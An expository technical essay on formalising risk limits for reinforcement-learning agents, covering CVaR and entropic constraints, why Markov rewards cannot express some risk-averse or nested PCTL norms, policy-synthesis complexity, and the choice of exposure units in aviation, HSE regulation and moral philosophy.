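Half of the mixture's runs follow B, and nearly all of these have zero cost, but CVaR averages only the worst 1 per cent of runs. In the mixture, that 1 per cent includes both B's rare disasters and runs of A at their regular cost of 10. The table shows what happens under a limit of 12 as the agent follows B more often.

| Probability of following B | Expected cost | VaR | CVaR | CVaR at most 12? |
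|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 0.5 | 5.05 | 10 | 14.5 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 10 | 18.9 | no |
| 0.998 | 0.12 | 0 | 11.98 | yes |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | yes |

No expected reward can express this limit. A and B would both have to reach the threshold, and their even mixture's expected reward is the average of theirs, so it would reach the threshold too. This holds for every trajectory-level reward, so adding memory to the state does not help. Using several rewards, each with its own threshold, does not help either, because a mixture of two policies that meet every threshold also meets every threshold. The office robot with two probability limits needed two rewards because a mixture of two unacceptable policies was acceptable, which never happens with a single CVaR limit.

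This result is consistent with the convexity of CVaR, a property that makes it attractive to investors. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if losses are convex in the portfolio, then so is CVaR, which means that blending two portfolios never gives a CVaR above the weighted average of theirs. Blending averages the two portfolios' losses in each case, whereas mixing policies selects one policy for the whole run. If an investor held half of A and half of B, the cost would always be at least 5, with a further 50 in one case out of 1,000. The CVaR would be 5 + 5 = 10, compared with 14.5 for the coin toss.

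A CVaR limit can still be written in terms of expected values, but as a choice among many tests. Chow and colleagues prove that a policy meets the limit CVaR(C) ≤ d if and only if there is some s for which

s + E[(C − s)⁺] / β ≤ d.

With d = 12, policy A passes for s = 10 but fails for s = 0, where its value is 1,000. Policy B passes for s = 0 but fails for s = 10, where its value is 19. The even mixture fails for every s.

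Fixing s in advance gives a safe test with a single threshold. With s = 10, the test is E[(C − 10)⁺] ≤ 0.02. Every policy that passes has a CVaR of at most 12, but the test wrongly rejects B. It accepts A and all mixtures that follow B with probability up to about 0.22, which are exactly the acceptable mixtures on A's side of the gap.

A single threshold is exact if a run's cost can only be 0 or some fixed amount K. The CVaR is then K times V/β, where V is the probability that the cost is K, or K if V is above β. If entering the pedestrian zone has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the limit "CVaR at most 0.1" for β = 0.01 is the same as the robot's original norm, a violation probability of at most 0.001. The difficulty arises only if the cost can take at least three values, as in the example with 0, 10 and 100.

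### Minimising CVaR without a limit

Suppose the designer has no fixed limit and simply wants the lowest possible CVaR. The agent then has to minimise s + E[(C − s)⁺]/β over policies and over s, and it can do so in either order. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove this for a single decision, and Bäuerle and Ott apply it to Markov decision processes. If the designer knows a value s* at which the overall minimum occurs, a policy that maximises the expected value of the trajectory-level reward

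−(C − s*)⁺

has the lowest possible CVaR. The reward does not necessarily make all such policies optimal. If A and B are the agent's only options, both have the lowest CVaR, but the reward with s* = 10 favours A and the reward with s* = 0 favours B.

Bäuerle and Ott turn this into an ordinary decision process by storing the remaining allowance in the state. The allowance starts at s*, and a step with cost c changes it from s to (s − c)/γ. Dividing by γ corrects for the discount. If the allowance is negative at the end, the agent receives a penalty for the excess cost. For example, with γ = 1, an allowance of 10 and costs of 4 and 9, the allowance falls to 6 and then to −3, so the penalty is 3. They prove that the best action depends on the past only through the current state and the remaining allowance.

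The right s* is the VaR of the best policy, which the designer usually does not know before solving the problem. Bäuerle and Ott show that a best value of s exists for problems with a fixed number of steps and bounded costs, under some technical conditions. But a search for it can end at the wrong value. With A and B as the only options, the lowest achievable value of the formula is 10 at s = 0, rises to about 18.9 near s = 9.9 and returns to 10 at s = 10. If one of the two policies were slightly worse, a search that changed s only in small, improving steps could settle on the worse policy.

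A value of s that works in one environment can fail in another. Suppose that in the robot's home town, a safe route always costs 10, and a risky one costs 100 in one run out of 500 and nothing otherwise. Their CVaRs for β = 0.01 are 10 and 20, and with s = 10 the robot correctly takes the safe route. In a second town, the safe route always costs 20, and the risky one costs 10 in 99 per cent of runs and 500 in the other 1 per cent. With s = 10, the average cost above s is 10 for the safe route and 4.9 for the risky one, so the robot takes the risky route, even though its CVaR is 500 and the safe route's is 20. With s = 20, it would take the safe route.

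Bäuerle and Ott suggest that, as an approximation, a designer could fix the cost level s instead of β, which sets the fraction of runs that count as the worst. The aim is then to minimize the average amount by which cost exceeds s, and an expected reward expresses this aim in every environment. However, the designer no longer controls that fraction.

### Concave utilities and the limits of Markov rewards

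Economists often model caution with a concave utility function, which gives each additional unit of money less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns a return of 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average return, 5.5, but an agent that maximises the expected square root of the return chooses the sure 5, which scores about 2.24 compared with about 1.66 for the gamble.

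The square root of a run's return is a trajectory-level reward. To use it with a standard learning algorithm, the designer would need a new Markov reward whose total for each run is the square root of the old total. Taking the square root of the reward at each step does not work, because √4 + √5 is not √9. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 rules out every other choice on the same states and actions. It states that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards order all runs in the same way by their returns G₁ and G₂, then

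G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b above zero. Rescaling the return and adding a constant do not change an agent's attitude to risk, so no such reward makes the agent more cautious. Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards cannot reproduce the standard risk-averse utilities, which use exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic functions of the return, unless all runs have the same return to begin with.

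For example, suppose an agent has a single state and three actions with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the discount factor is 0.5. If the agent always takes the middle action, its return is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which equals 2. If it takes the best action once and the worst one forever after, its return is also 2. A second reward that orders all runs in the same way must also give these two runs equal returns. If the second reward assigns l, m and h to the worst, middle and best actions, then 2m = h + l, so m must lie halfway between l and h, as 1 does between 0 and 2.

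The general proof shows that such ties exist for any rewards. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, a run using only two actions can divide the total discounted weight between them in any proportion, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. Such runs can therefore attain any intermediate return, and the ties determine the second reward up to scale and a constant.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, but it does need some lower bound. Suppose the discount factor is 0.2, and one reward function gives the three actions rewards of 0, 1 and 2, while another gives them 0, 1 and 3. Under either function, the rewards after any step add up to at most 0.75 when discounted to that step, while the rewards for two different actions differ by at least 1. The first step at which two runs differ therefore decides which has the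 higher return, so both functions rank all runs in the same order. Yet scaling one function's returns and adding a constant can't produce the other's. This exception matters little in practice, since designers typically use discount factors of at least 0.9.

The argument about dividing the weight also applies to the reward −(C − s)⁺, though Theorem 2 does not directly cover this reward, which gives the same value to all runs that cost less than s. As a run shifts weight from the cheapest action to the most expensive one, the total of any Markov reward changes at a constant rate. But −(C − s)⁺ stays at 0 until C reaches s and then falls, so no Markov reward on the original states can match it for all runs if s lies between the lowest and highest possible costs.

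The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each final state can be reached by only one path. The final state then determines the whole history, and a designer can assign any value to it. They object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not have the same effect in a different one.

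### Keeping a running total

Storing the running total of reward in the state avoids the restriction in Theorem 2. If the total so far is y and the next step adds r, the designer sets the new reward for that step to U(y + r) − U(y), where U is the utility function. For example, if U is the square root and two steps add 4 and then 5 to a total of zero, the new rewards are 2 and 1, which sum to 3, the square root of 9. Each new reward depends only on the extended state and the action, so it is a Markov reward on the extended state space.

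In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder analyse a version for costs in which the agent incurs the full utility at the end. They prove that the best policy needs only the current state, the accumulated cost and the number of steps left. If later costs are discounted, it generally also needs the current discount. With an exponential utility and no discounting, the accumulated cost multiplies all future values by the same factor, so the agent can ignore it when choosing an action. But the algorithm then multiplies the values of successive steps instead of adding them, so it still doesn't maximise the expected sum of a Markov reward on the original states.

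A risk limit can also be based on a utility function U. Bäuerle and Rieder study the certainty equivalent, U⁻¹(E[U(C)]), which is the sure cost that the decision maker considers as bad as the uncertain cost C. A cautious decision maker has an increasing convex U, which gives large costs more weight. Since U is increasing, the certainty equivalent is at most d exactly when E[U(C)] is at most U(d). A threshold on one expected trajectory-level reward therefore expresses the limit exactly, even for mixtures.

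With an exponential U, the certainty equivalent becomes the entropic risk measure, (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)], where a larger θ means more caution. *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2024) treats both this measure and CVaR as optimized certainty equivalents. However, a limit on entropic risk can be expressed as a single threshold on expected reward, while a limit on CVaR generally cannot. For θ = 0.05, the sure cost of 10 has an entropic risk of 10, the one-in-a-thousand cost of 100 has about 2.8, and a 50-50 mixture of the two has about 6.7, between the other two values.

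With the entropic limit, the designer has to choose θ instead of a fraction of worst runs, and the result can be very sensitive to that choice. Raising θ from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the entropic risk of the rare cost from about 2.8 to about 31, while that of the sure cost stays at 10. Under a limit of 12, the policy with the rare cost would be acceptable at the smaller θ but not at the larger one.

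## Probability limits inside other probability limits

PCTL lets a designer join probability limits with "and", "or" and "not", or put one limit inside another. Under a single unnested limit, a mixture of two acceptable policies is always acceptable and a mixture of two unacceptable ones never is, so one threshold on expected reward can separate the two groups. Under more complex formulas, either property can fail, and then no single threshold on expected reward can separate them.

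### Limits joined by "and" or "or"

A formula that joins several limits with "and" may need a separate reward and threshold for each limit, as with the office robot that had to deliver coffee and avoid a decoration. However, mixtures of acceptable policies are still acceptable.

With "or", a mixture of acceptable policies can be unacceptable. Suppose a robot can carry one cup per run, and the norm is

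P≥0.9 [ F coffee ] ∨ P≥0.9 [ F tea ]

where ∨ means "or". A policy that always brings coffee meets the norm, and so does one that always brings tea. Their even mixture brings each drink in only half of all runs, so it fails. As with CVaR limits, no expected reward can therefore measure the norm, and requiring the policy to reach several thresholds at once does not help. The designer needs one reward for coffee, one for tea, and a rule that accepts a policy if it reaches either threshold.

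The position of "or" matters. With "or" inside the brackets, the formula P≥0.9 [ F (coffee ∨ tea) ] limits the probability of one event, that the run brings some drink. The even mixture satisfies the formula because it brings a drink with probability 1, and a single reward with a threshold can express this limit.

Whether an unnested formula holds depends on a finite list of probabilities. Each probability is an expected total reward if the state includes an automaton's memory, and the formula determines which combinations of thresholds are acceptable.

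### Two junctions

A nested limit depends on how likely an event is from each point that a run reaches. Suppose chance takes a robot to junction 1 or junction 2, with probability 0.5 each, and at either junction the robot can take a safe exit or a dangerous one. The norm is that, with probability at least 0.5, the next state is one from which the robot takes the safe exit with probability at least 0.9:

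P≥0.5 [ X P≥0.9 [ F safe ] ]

| Policy | Safe exit from junction 1 | Safe exit from junction 2 | Overall chance of a safe exit | Chance that the next state qualifies | Within the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at junction 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Safe at junction 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Even mixture of these two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| Mostly safe at both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | no |

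As in the coffee-or-tea example, the even mixture fails, so no trajectory-level reward with a threshold can express the norm. The last policy in the table exits safely far more often than the two that pass, but it also fails because the norm favors concentrating the danger at one junction.

The mixture fails only if the history does not record the coin toss. Ohlmann and colleagues evaluate a formula in a Markov chain whose states are the histories of the decision process. If the robot tosses its coin privately, the history at junction 1 is the same for heads and tails, and a safe exit follows it with probability 0.5. If a lamp on the robot shows the result and the state includes the lamp, a safe exit follows each history with probability either 1 or 0, so half of the histories qualify and the mixture passes. The robot takes the same exits with the same probabilities in both cases.

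At junction 1, the inner limit alone is equivalent to a threshold of 0 on an expected reward that gives 0.1 to runs that pass junction 1 and exit safely, −0.9 to runs that pass it and exit dangerously, and 0 to all others. But the outer limit adds up the probabilities of the states whose inner limits hold, so each state counts fully or not at all, and an expected reward cannot reproduce that jump.

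What the norm requires depends on the environment. When the robot is equally likely to reach either junction, only one of them has to qualify, so the norm works like an "or". If the robot had a 0.6 probability of reaching junction 1, a policy would comply exactly when junction 1 qualified, so a single threshold would express the norm. If the outer limit were 1, both junctions would have to qualify, and the norm would work like an "and".

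*Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston et al., 2022) gives an example that works like an "and": at every point of every run, the probability of reaching a good state within five steps must be at least 0.95. Any mixture of policies that satisfy this formula also satisfies it. After any history, the mixture's probability of reaching a good state in time is a weighted average of the probabilities under the policies that could have produced that history, so it is also at least 0.95. But the formula applies this threshold separately to every history the policy can produce, and there may be infinitely many.

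### When the safest policy fails

In an example by Ohlmann and colleagues, the policy most likely to avoid an accident violates a nested limit that a different policy meets. The norm is

P≥7/12 [ G P≥7/12 [ G ¬accident ] ]

The nested limit requires that, with probability at least 7/12, the run never enters a state from which the probability of avoiding an accident is below 7/12. The safest policy avoids an accident with probability 3/4, but it stays out of those states with probability only 1/2, so it violates the limit. A different policy stays out of them with probability 2/3 and satisfies the limit.

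A robot with two routes can produce these figures. The ramp route leads to a safe hall in half of runs and otherwise to a ramp, where an accident follows with probability 0.5. The direct route leads to the hall in two thirds of runs and straight to an accident in the rest. The ramp route has fewer accidents overall, one in four versus one in three, but it fails the norm because half of its runs reach the ramp.

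A nested formula can also distinguish two systems that satisfy the same unnested formulas. Suppose every run on a lobby route enters a lobby and then has an accident with probability 1/4. On both this route and the ramp route, an accident happens at the second step with probability 1/4 and never at any other step. If the hall, the ramp and the lobby carry the same labels, every sequence of labels has the same probability on both routes. Unnested formulas depend only on these probabilities, so both routes satisfy the same ones. The lobby route satisfies the nested norm, because a run in the lobby still has a 3/4 chance of avoiding an accident, but the ramp route violates it.

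This comparison proves a theorem that Ohlmann and colleagues state: some nested formulas have no unnested equivalent. Their own proof uses a formula that does not establish it,

P≥1 [ c W P≥1/2 [ c W (c ∧ a) ] ]

where W ("weak until") is like U but is also true if its first part holds forever. This formula is equivalent to its inner limit. If the inner limit holds at the start, the outer formula is true at once. Conversely, if the outer formula is true, every run (apart from a set with probability zero) either stays in c forever, which satisfies the inner path formula, or stays in c until it reaches a state from which that path formula holds with probability at least 1/2. The overall probability is therefore at least 1/2 as well.

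### What the agent could do and what it will do

Skalse and Abate study related tasks that they call modal, which concern what is possible for the agent. For example, the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" requires the agent to keep the option of returning, even if it never returns. They formalise such a task with a reward R(s, a, τ) that may depend on the transition function τ as well as on the state and action. For instance, the agent might lose 1 unit of reward whenever it enters a state from which it cannot get back to the start.

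Their Theorem 3 shows that, in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does, because the designer can insert the known τ into R(s, a, τ). But no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on τ makes no real difference. Suppose a storeroom door opens from the inside in one building and locks behind the robot in another. The reward for entering the storeroom should be 0 in the first building and −1 in the second, but a reward that depends only on the state and action must be the same in both.

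Skalse and Abate argue that a separate reward for each environment is not enough, because to write each one the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return to the start. They add that modal instructions could help when an agent trains in a simulation and then works in the real world. The simulation may understate the risk, so the agent may be safer if it avoids risky states as well as unsafe ones.

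How closely nested probability limits resemble modal tasks depends on how one reads the inner limit. If it means that the robot could exit safely with probability at least 0.9, then whether a junction qualifies depends only on the environment. Both junctions qualify under every policy, so the designer can label them in advance and treat the norm as unnested. If the inner limit instead concerns what the robot will do under its actual policy, no such labels exist. Theorem 3 does not help here, because its modal rewards cannot depend on the policy. Even though the two junctions form a single, fully known environment, no expected reward measures the norm under this reading.

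The same ambiguity arises when a formula contains several limits side by side. In *Planning for Stochastic Games with Co-safe Objectives*, Song, Feng and Zhang (2015) devise a game in which a gambler starts with 10 credits. A bold button adds 10 credits or takes 8 with equal probability, and a cautious one adds 2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes 1. The gambler wants a probability above 0.2 of reaching 20 credits. He also wants a probability of at most 0.3 that, throughout the next n rounds, he is more likely than not to end up broke. Song and colleagues point out that some logics allow bold play to satisfy the first requirement and cautious play to satisfy the second, although the gambler needs one strategy that satisfies both.

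In this game, cautious play alone meets both requirements, because it gains one credit per round on average and leads to ruin with a probability of about 0.00004. But if the norm for the robot with one cup required coffee and tea each with probability at least 0.9, a separate policy could meet each limit, while no single policy could meet both.

### How hard it is to find a policy

The synthesis problem is the search for one policy that satisfies a formula. Such a policy may need randomness, as the office robot did, and may also need memory. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and must be certain to visit two rooms within three steps, passing through the hall between them. It must remember which room it has visited. A memoryless policy that picks room A with probability r each time visits both rooms with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most 0.5.

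Bordais and colleagues collect results on how hard synthesis is for a slight extension of PCTL that can also compare probabilities, for instance by requiring one event to be at least twice as likely as another. In a bounded formula, every temporal operator has a limit on the number of steps.

| What the policy may use | Bounded formulas | Bounded formulas that must hold at all times | All formulas |
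|---|---|---|---|
| Neither memory nor randomness | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Randomness only | in PSPACE | in PSPACE | in EXPTIME |
| Memory only | PSPACE-complete | in 2EXPTIME | undecidable |
| Memory and randomness | in EXPSPACE | undecidable | undecidable |

For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed policy quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in all cases. PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and EXPSPACE problems with memory that grows at most exponentially. EXPTIME problems can be solved in time that grows at most exponentially, and 2EXPTIME problems in time that grows at most doubly exponentially. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

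Ohlmann and colleagues contradict themselves about whether synthesis for ordinary PCTL is decidable. In their introduction, they call it undecidable for policies with memory, but in their table of results, they list it as unknown for policies with memory and randomness. They explain that the existing proofs concern somewhat richer logics and do not carry over directly.

One of the works they cite settles the matter in favour of the introduction. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, prove that synthesis is undecidable for ordinary PCTL, whether or not a policy with memory may also randomise. Their formulas compare no probabilities with each other and use no step limits. They need only four temporal requirements: that something eventually happen with probability exactly 5/8, with probability 1 or with probability above 0, and that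 something always hold with probability 1. Ohlmann and colleagues' version of PCTL can express "exactly 5/8" by joining two limits:

P≥5/8 [ F a ] ∧ P≥3/8 [ G ¬a ]

The proof encodes the computations of a Minsky machine, a simple computer that stores whole numbers in counters, so that a suitable policy exists exactly when the machine has a certain kind of infinite computation. Brázdil and colleagues chose 5/8 for convenience and note that any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work. Without such a probability, only the other three requirements remain, and the problem becomes decidable. An algorithm can then determine in exponential time whether a deterministic policy with memory exists, and finite memory is always enough.

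Synthesis for their small set of formulas with 5/8 remains undecidable even when the agent is limited to a finite memory. An algorithm can try finite-memory policies one by one and will eventually find a suitable one if it exists, but the search may go on forever if none does.

A smaller disagreement concerns the complexity of synthesising policies that randomise but have no memory. Brázdil and colleagues say an earlier work places this problem in PSPACE. Bordais and colleagues examined that work and found a proof only for EXPTIME, so the table gives the weaker bound.

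Other restrictions on the formula also make synthesis decidable. Song and colleagues prove this for co-safe PCTL, in which a finite part of the tree of possible runs is enough to confirm any true formula. For example, "the robot reaches the goal with probability above 0.95" is co-safe, but replacing "above" with "at least" makes it not co-safe, because the probability may reach 0.95 only in the limit. Ohlmann and colleagues describe the problem as open for safe PCTL, in which a finite part of the tree is enough to refute any false formula. For several unnested probability limits on reaching or avoiding states, linear programming finds a policy in polynomial time.

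### An algorithm for some nested safety limits

Ohlmann and colleagues offer a partial solution for a fragment they call Continuing PCTL, or CPCTL:

Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥q [ φ ]

φ ::= Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)

A path formula in this fragment requires Φ₁ to hold either forever or up to and including a moment when Φ₂ also holds. The fragment has no "or" and no "next", so it excludes the two-junction norm. But it includes nested limits such as the one that ruled out the ramp route, since G Φ is the special case where Φ₂ can never hold.

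Their method adds a record to each state. For every limit in the formula, the record contains a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the path formula holds from that state. It also marks which parts of the formula the policy must satisfy. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and a new record for each possible next state. If a record marks P≥q [ φ ] as true, its bound for φ must be at least q. Unless Φ₂ already holds, the bound also cannot exceed the average of the bounds in the possible next states, and it must be zero if the record does not mark Φ₁ as true.

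For the ramp route, the outer bound is 1 in the hall and 0 on the ramp, because the inner probability on the ramp is 0.5, which is below 7/12. The outer bound at the start can therefore be at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is too low. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if every record the agent can reach is consistent, all its guarantees are true. Such step-by-step checks work for safety formulas but are not enough for "eventually reach the goal", because a robot could carry forward a guarantee of 1 at every step and never arrive.

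The algorithm, CPCTL-VI, keeps a set of achievable records for each state. It starts with guarantees of probability 1 that a policy can meet by staying forever in states with suitable labels, then repeatedly works backwards from possible next states to find more records. It stops when the starting state has a record that meets every limit. Each record corresponds to a real policy, which uses the records as its memory.

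The algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy only if some policy would still satisfy the formula after every threshold was raised slightly. Ohlmann and colleagues call this the generalised Slater assumption, after a standard condition in optimisation. A formula with a threshold of 1 never meets this assumption, although the initial records already cover simple absolute bans. If no policy satisfies the formula, the loop never ends, so CPCTL-VI can find policies but cannot establish that none exists. It therefore does not show that synthesis for CPCTL is decidable.

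They tested it on a simulated robot crossing a slippery floor, with a wall separating two corridors. The left corridor became slipperier towards an unsafe edge, and the right corridor was moderately slippery. A state counted as very dangerous if the robot's chance, from there, of avoiding the unsafe edges until it reached the goal was below 0.6. The aim was to maximise the probability of never entering such a state. On a 7 × 7 grid, the best policy was to take the right corridor and try to stay in the fifth column. This policy had a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge than one using the left corridor, but a lower risk of entering a very dangerous state.

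In a 9 × 10 grid, the wall had a hole. The best policy followed the right side of the wall, but switched to the left side if the robot slipped too far left and the wall blocked its way back. Here the curve of achievable guarantees was not convex, so the algorithm could not safely average the points it had found to fill the gaps between them. The two small grids show that the method can work, but not how it would scale. Ohlmann and colleagues did not compare it with other methods because they knew of none that handled such formulas.

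### Obligations as constraints on learning

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) use PCTL to state what an agent ought to do. They use Expected Act Utilitarianism, a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) with formulas that mean "the agent ought to see to it that φ", where φ is a PCTL formula. The agent has this obligation if φ holds when it takes the actions with the highest expected value.

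Makarova and Abbas separate the agent's mission from its obligations. A home care robot might earn a reward for quickly reminding someone to take medicine and making breakfast, while its obligations concern privacy and the order of the tasks. Since obligations come from optimal action, Makarova and Abbas suppose that they reflect a second, unstated reward. In their view, meeting the obligation means maximising this hidden reward, and among the policies that do so, the agent should choose the one with the highest mission reward.

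This interpretation requires a reward that all compliant policies maximise and no others do. As shown earlier, no such reward exists for most probability limits if the agent can mix policies. Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic, memoryless policies, for which it sometimes exists. They suspect that Markov rewards cannot capture PCTL requirements, and they recognise that this leads to circular reasoning. A designer who wants to assign values to whole histories needs a criterion, and a logical formula is the obvious candidate, but the values were supposed to explain the obligation. Their algorithm avoids the problem because it uses the formula directly and never constructs the hidden reward.

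The algorithm handles limits of the form P≥λ [ Φ U Ψ ]. It starts with a compliant policy and goes through the states one by one. At each state, it considers only actions after which the path formula would still hold with probability at least λ, and switches to the one with the highest mission value if that improves the policy. Makarova and Abbas state that every policy along the way complies with the limit and that the last one is a local optimum, meaning no permitted change in a single state would improve it.

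The proof of compliance has a gap, because the algorithm checks the probability from the state where the action changes, while the limit applies from the start. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.85. It reaches a bridge with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. From the bridge, a safe action always reaches the goal, and a higher-reward action reaches it with probability 0.9. With the safe action, the overall probability of success is 0.9. The algorithm accepts the higher-reward action because 0.9 is above 0.85, but the overall probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which violates the limit.

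For nested formulas, Makarova and Abbas propose the usual technique of labelling each state with the parts of the formula that hold there. But at the two junctions, which parts hold depends on the policy, so the algorithm would have to update the labels whenever the policy changed.

They tested only unnested formulas, on two small decision processes, and found the true optimum by checking every policy. In the four-state process, the algorithm found the best permitted policy for both formulas they tried. In the other, a six-state model of a robot on a grid, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, when the best permitted policy had a value of 78.71. Occasional random changes of action helped it escape such local optima. With a stricter formula, which required a probability of at least 0.85 that the robot would reach a goal without first entering a hazard, the best setting found the optimum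 in 42 of 100 runs.

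## Over what period, and from what moment, the probability is counted

A risk limit needs a starting moment, as the example of the robot at the bridge shows. It also needs a unit of exposure, since "one in a thousand" may mean per step, per delivery or per year.

### One in a thousand per what

Suppose each step has a probability p of causing a violation, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one violation in n steps is then

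1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step independently has probability p = 0.001 of violating the constraint, the probability of at least one violation in n = 1,000 steps is about 0.63. To keep that probability at 0.001, p has to be about one in a million.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 5,000 deliveries a year of 200 steps each, for a total of a million steps. The table shows what a limit of 0.001 permits in each unit, assuming all steps are equally risky and independent.

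| Unit of the limit | Permitted risk per step | Chance of a violation in one delivery | Chance of a violation in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.001 | 18% | almost 100% |
| Delivery | 0.000005 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Year | 0.000000001 | 0.00002% | 0.1% |

Without independence between steps, the risk per step gives only wide bounds on the total risk. If each of 1,000 steps has a risk of 0.001, the total can range from 0.001, when all the violations fall in the same runs, to 1, when no run contains more than one. But the total never exceeds the sum of the risks at each step, so a limit of one in a million per step always keeps the total over 1,000 steps to at most 0.001.

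Any constant risk per step makes a violation certain over an unlimited run. The total probability of a violation can stay within 0.001 only if the risk keeps falling, for example if it is 0.0005 on the first day and halves every day after that. Few machines become safer at that rate, so a norm for a robot with no retirement date usually has to specify a time period.

The unit also affects what the operator has an incentive to do. Under a limit per delivery, the company can relabel one tour with ten parcels as ten deliveries and so permit itself almost ten times the risk. A limit per hour invites a different trick. Let N be the number of violations in a run and T its length in hours. A limit of r violations per hour, averaged over all runs, is E[N]/E[T] ≤ r, which is the same as

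E[rT − N] ≥ 0.

A threshold on a single expected reward can therefore express the limit, if the reward is r for each hour and −1 for each violation. If a half-hour delivery has an expected 0.001 violations, its rate is 0.002 per hour, twice a limit of 0.001 per hour. The robot can meet the limit by waiting in the depot for another half hour, but waiting doesn't make pedestrians any safer.

### The units of official limits

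Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts risk per person per year. The framework in its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) draws the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk for workers at a one-in-a-thousand chance of death per year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies this framework to major industrial hazards and describes three regions of risk. In the highest, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle one, it must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the lowest, following established good practice may be enough. HSE's limit is thus less permissive than the robot's norm, which requires no further reduction once the risk is below 0.001.

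A worker who spends 40 years at the limit has a 3.9 per cent chance of dying from the job. If an employer has 1,000 such workers and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies in a given year is 63 per cent, calculated as for the 1,000 steps. The guidance has separate criteria for this wider "societal" risk. The distinction goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inquiry's 1986 report recommended guidelines on both individual and social risk.

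Aviation regulators count the probability of failure per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the usual target for catastrophic failures starts from a limit for the whole aircraft, whose systems should together cause fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that limit equally among them means each can have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour.

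The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, calls the measure "Average Probability per Flight Hour". According to the technical website MathPages, engineers divide the average probability of the accident per flight by the average length of a flight. This division matters for a failure that is dangerous only on landing. If its probability is five in a billion per flight, it meets the target on an aircraft whose flights average ten hours. On an aircraft whose flights average an hour, its hourly probability is five times the target, although passengers on both face the same risk per landing. The federation prefers hours because it thinks exposure time relates best to people's lives, but for such a failure a count per flight describes the danger better.

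Most of the millionfold difference between the British and aviation figures comes from their units. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year in aircraft that just meet the target for all systems together has a yearly risk of death of 800 × 0.0000001, or 0.00008, if every accident the target covers is fatal to the pilot. That is about a twelfth of HSE's limit for workers.

### Acts that are each within the limit

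Moral philosophers face the problem of units when a rule forbids an act absolutely but the agent is unsure whether a given act would break it. One answer is to forbid the act if the probability that it breaks the rule is above some threshold t. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such thresholds lead to contradictory advice.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives a version of their example in which two skiers are on separate paths down a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a sniper can stop them. The sniper ought to shoot a skier who means to kill, but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose t is 0.1 and each skier independently has a 0.09 probability of being unaware. The sniper then ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second. But the probability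 that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.91², or about 0.17, so the sniper ought not to shoot both.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every theory on which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of another. He bases it on a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If one act is right whether or not the agent does a second, and the second is right whether or not the agent does the first, then doing both is right. The condition "whether or not" excludes cases such as making two cuts to a bomb when either cut alone would defuse it but both together would set it off. Huemer finds the alternatives to a threshold no better. A ban on any risk forbids nearly everything, since almost any act might break a forgotten promise, and a ban that applies only when a violation is certain almost never applies.

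A defender could apply the threshold to all of an agent's acts taken together. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose the threshold t is 0.1 and courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below 0.0001, a thousandth of t. A million convictions near that level would include about 100 innocent people, and the probability of convicting at least one would be almost 1. A cumulative limit would therefore forbid nearly any system of criminal justice in a large country. If each jury counts only its own past risks, the standard of proof depends on which jury hears the case. With a limit of 5 per cent, most juries could convict at 95 per cent certainty, but one that had already convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need 99 per cent.

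In 2008, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson that if the rule against killing the innocent rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, the threshold applies separately to each potential victim. On this view, the sniper may shoot both skiers, because neither faces a risk of wrongful death above t. HSE's limit for workers also applies to each person separately.

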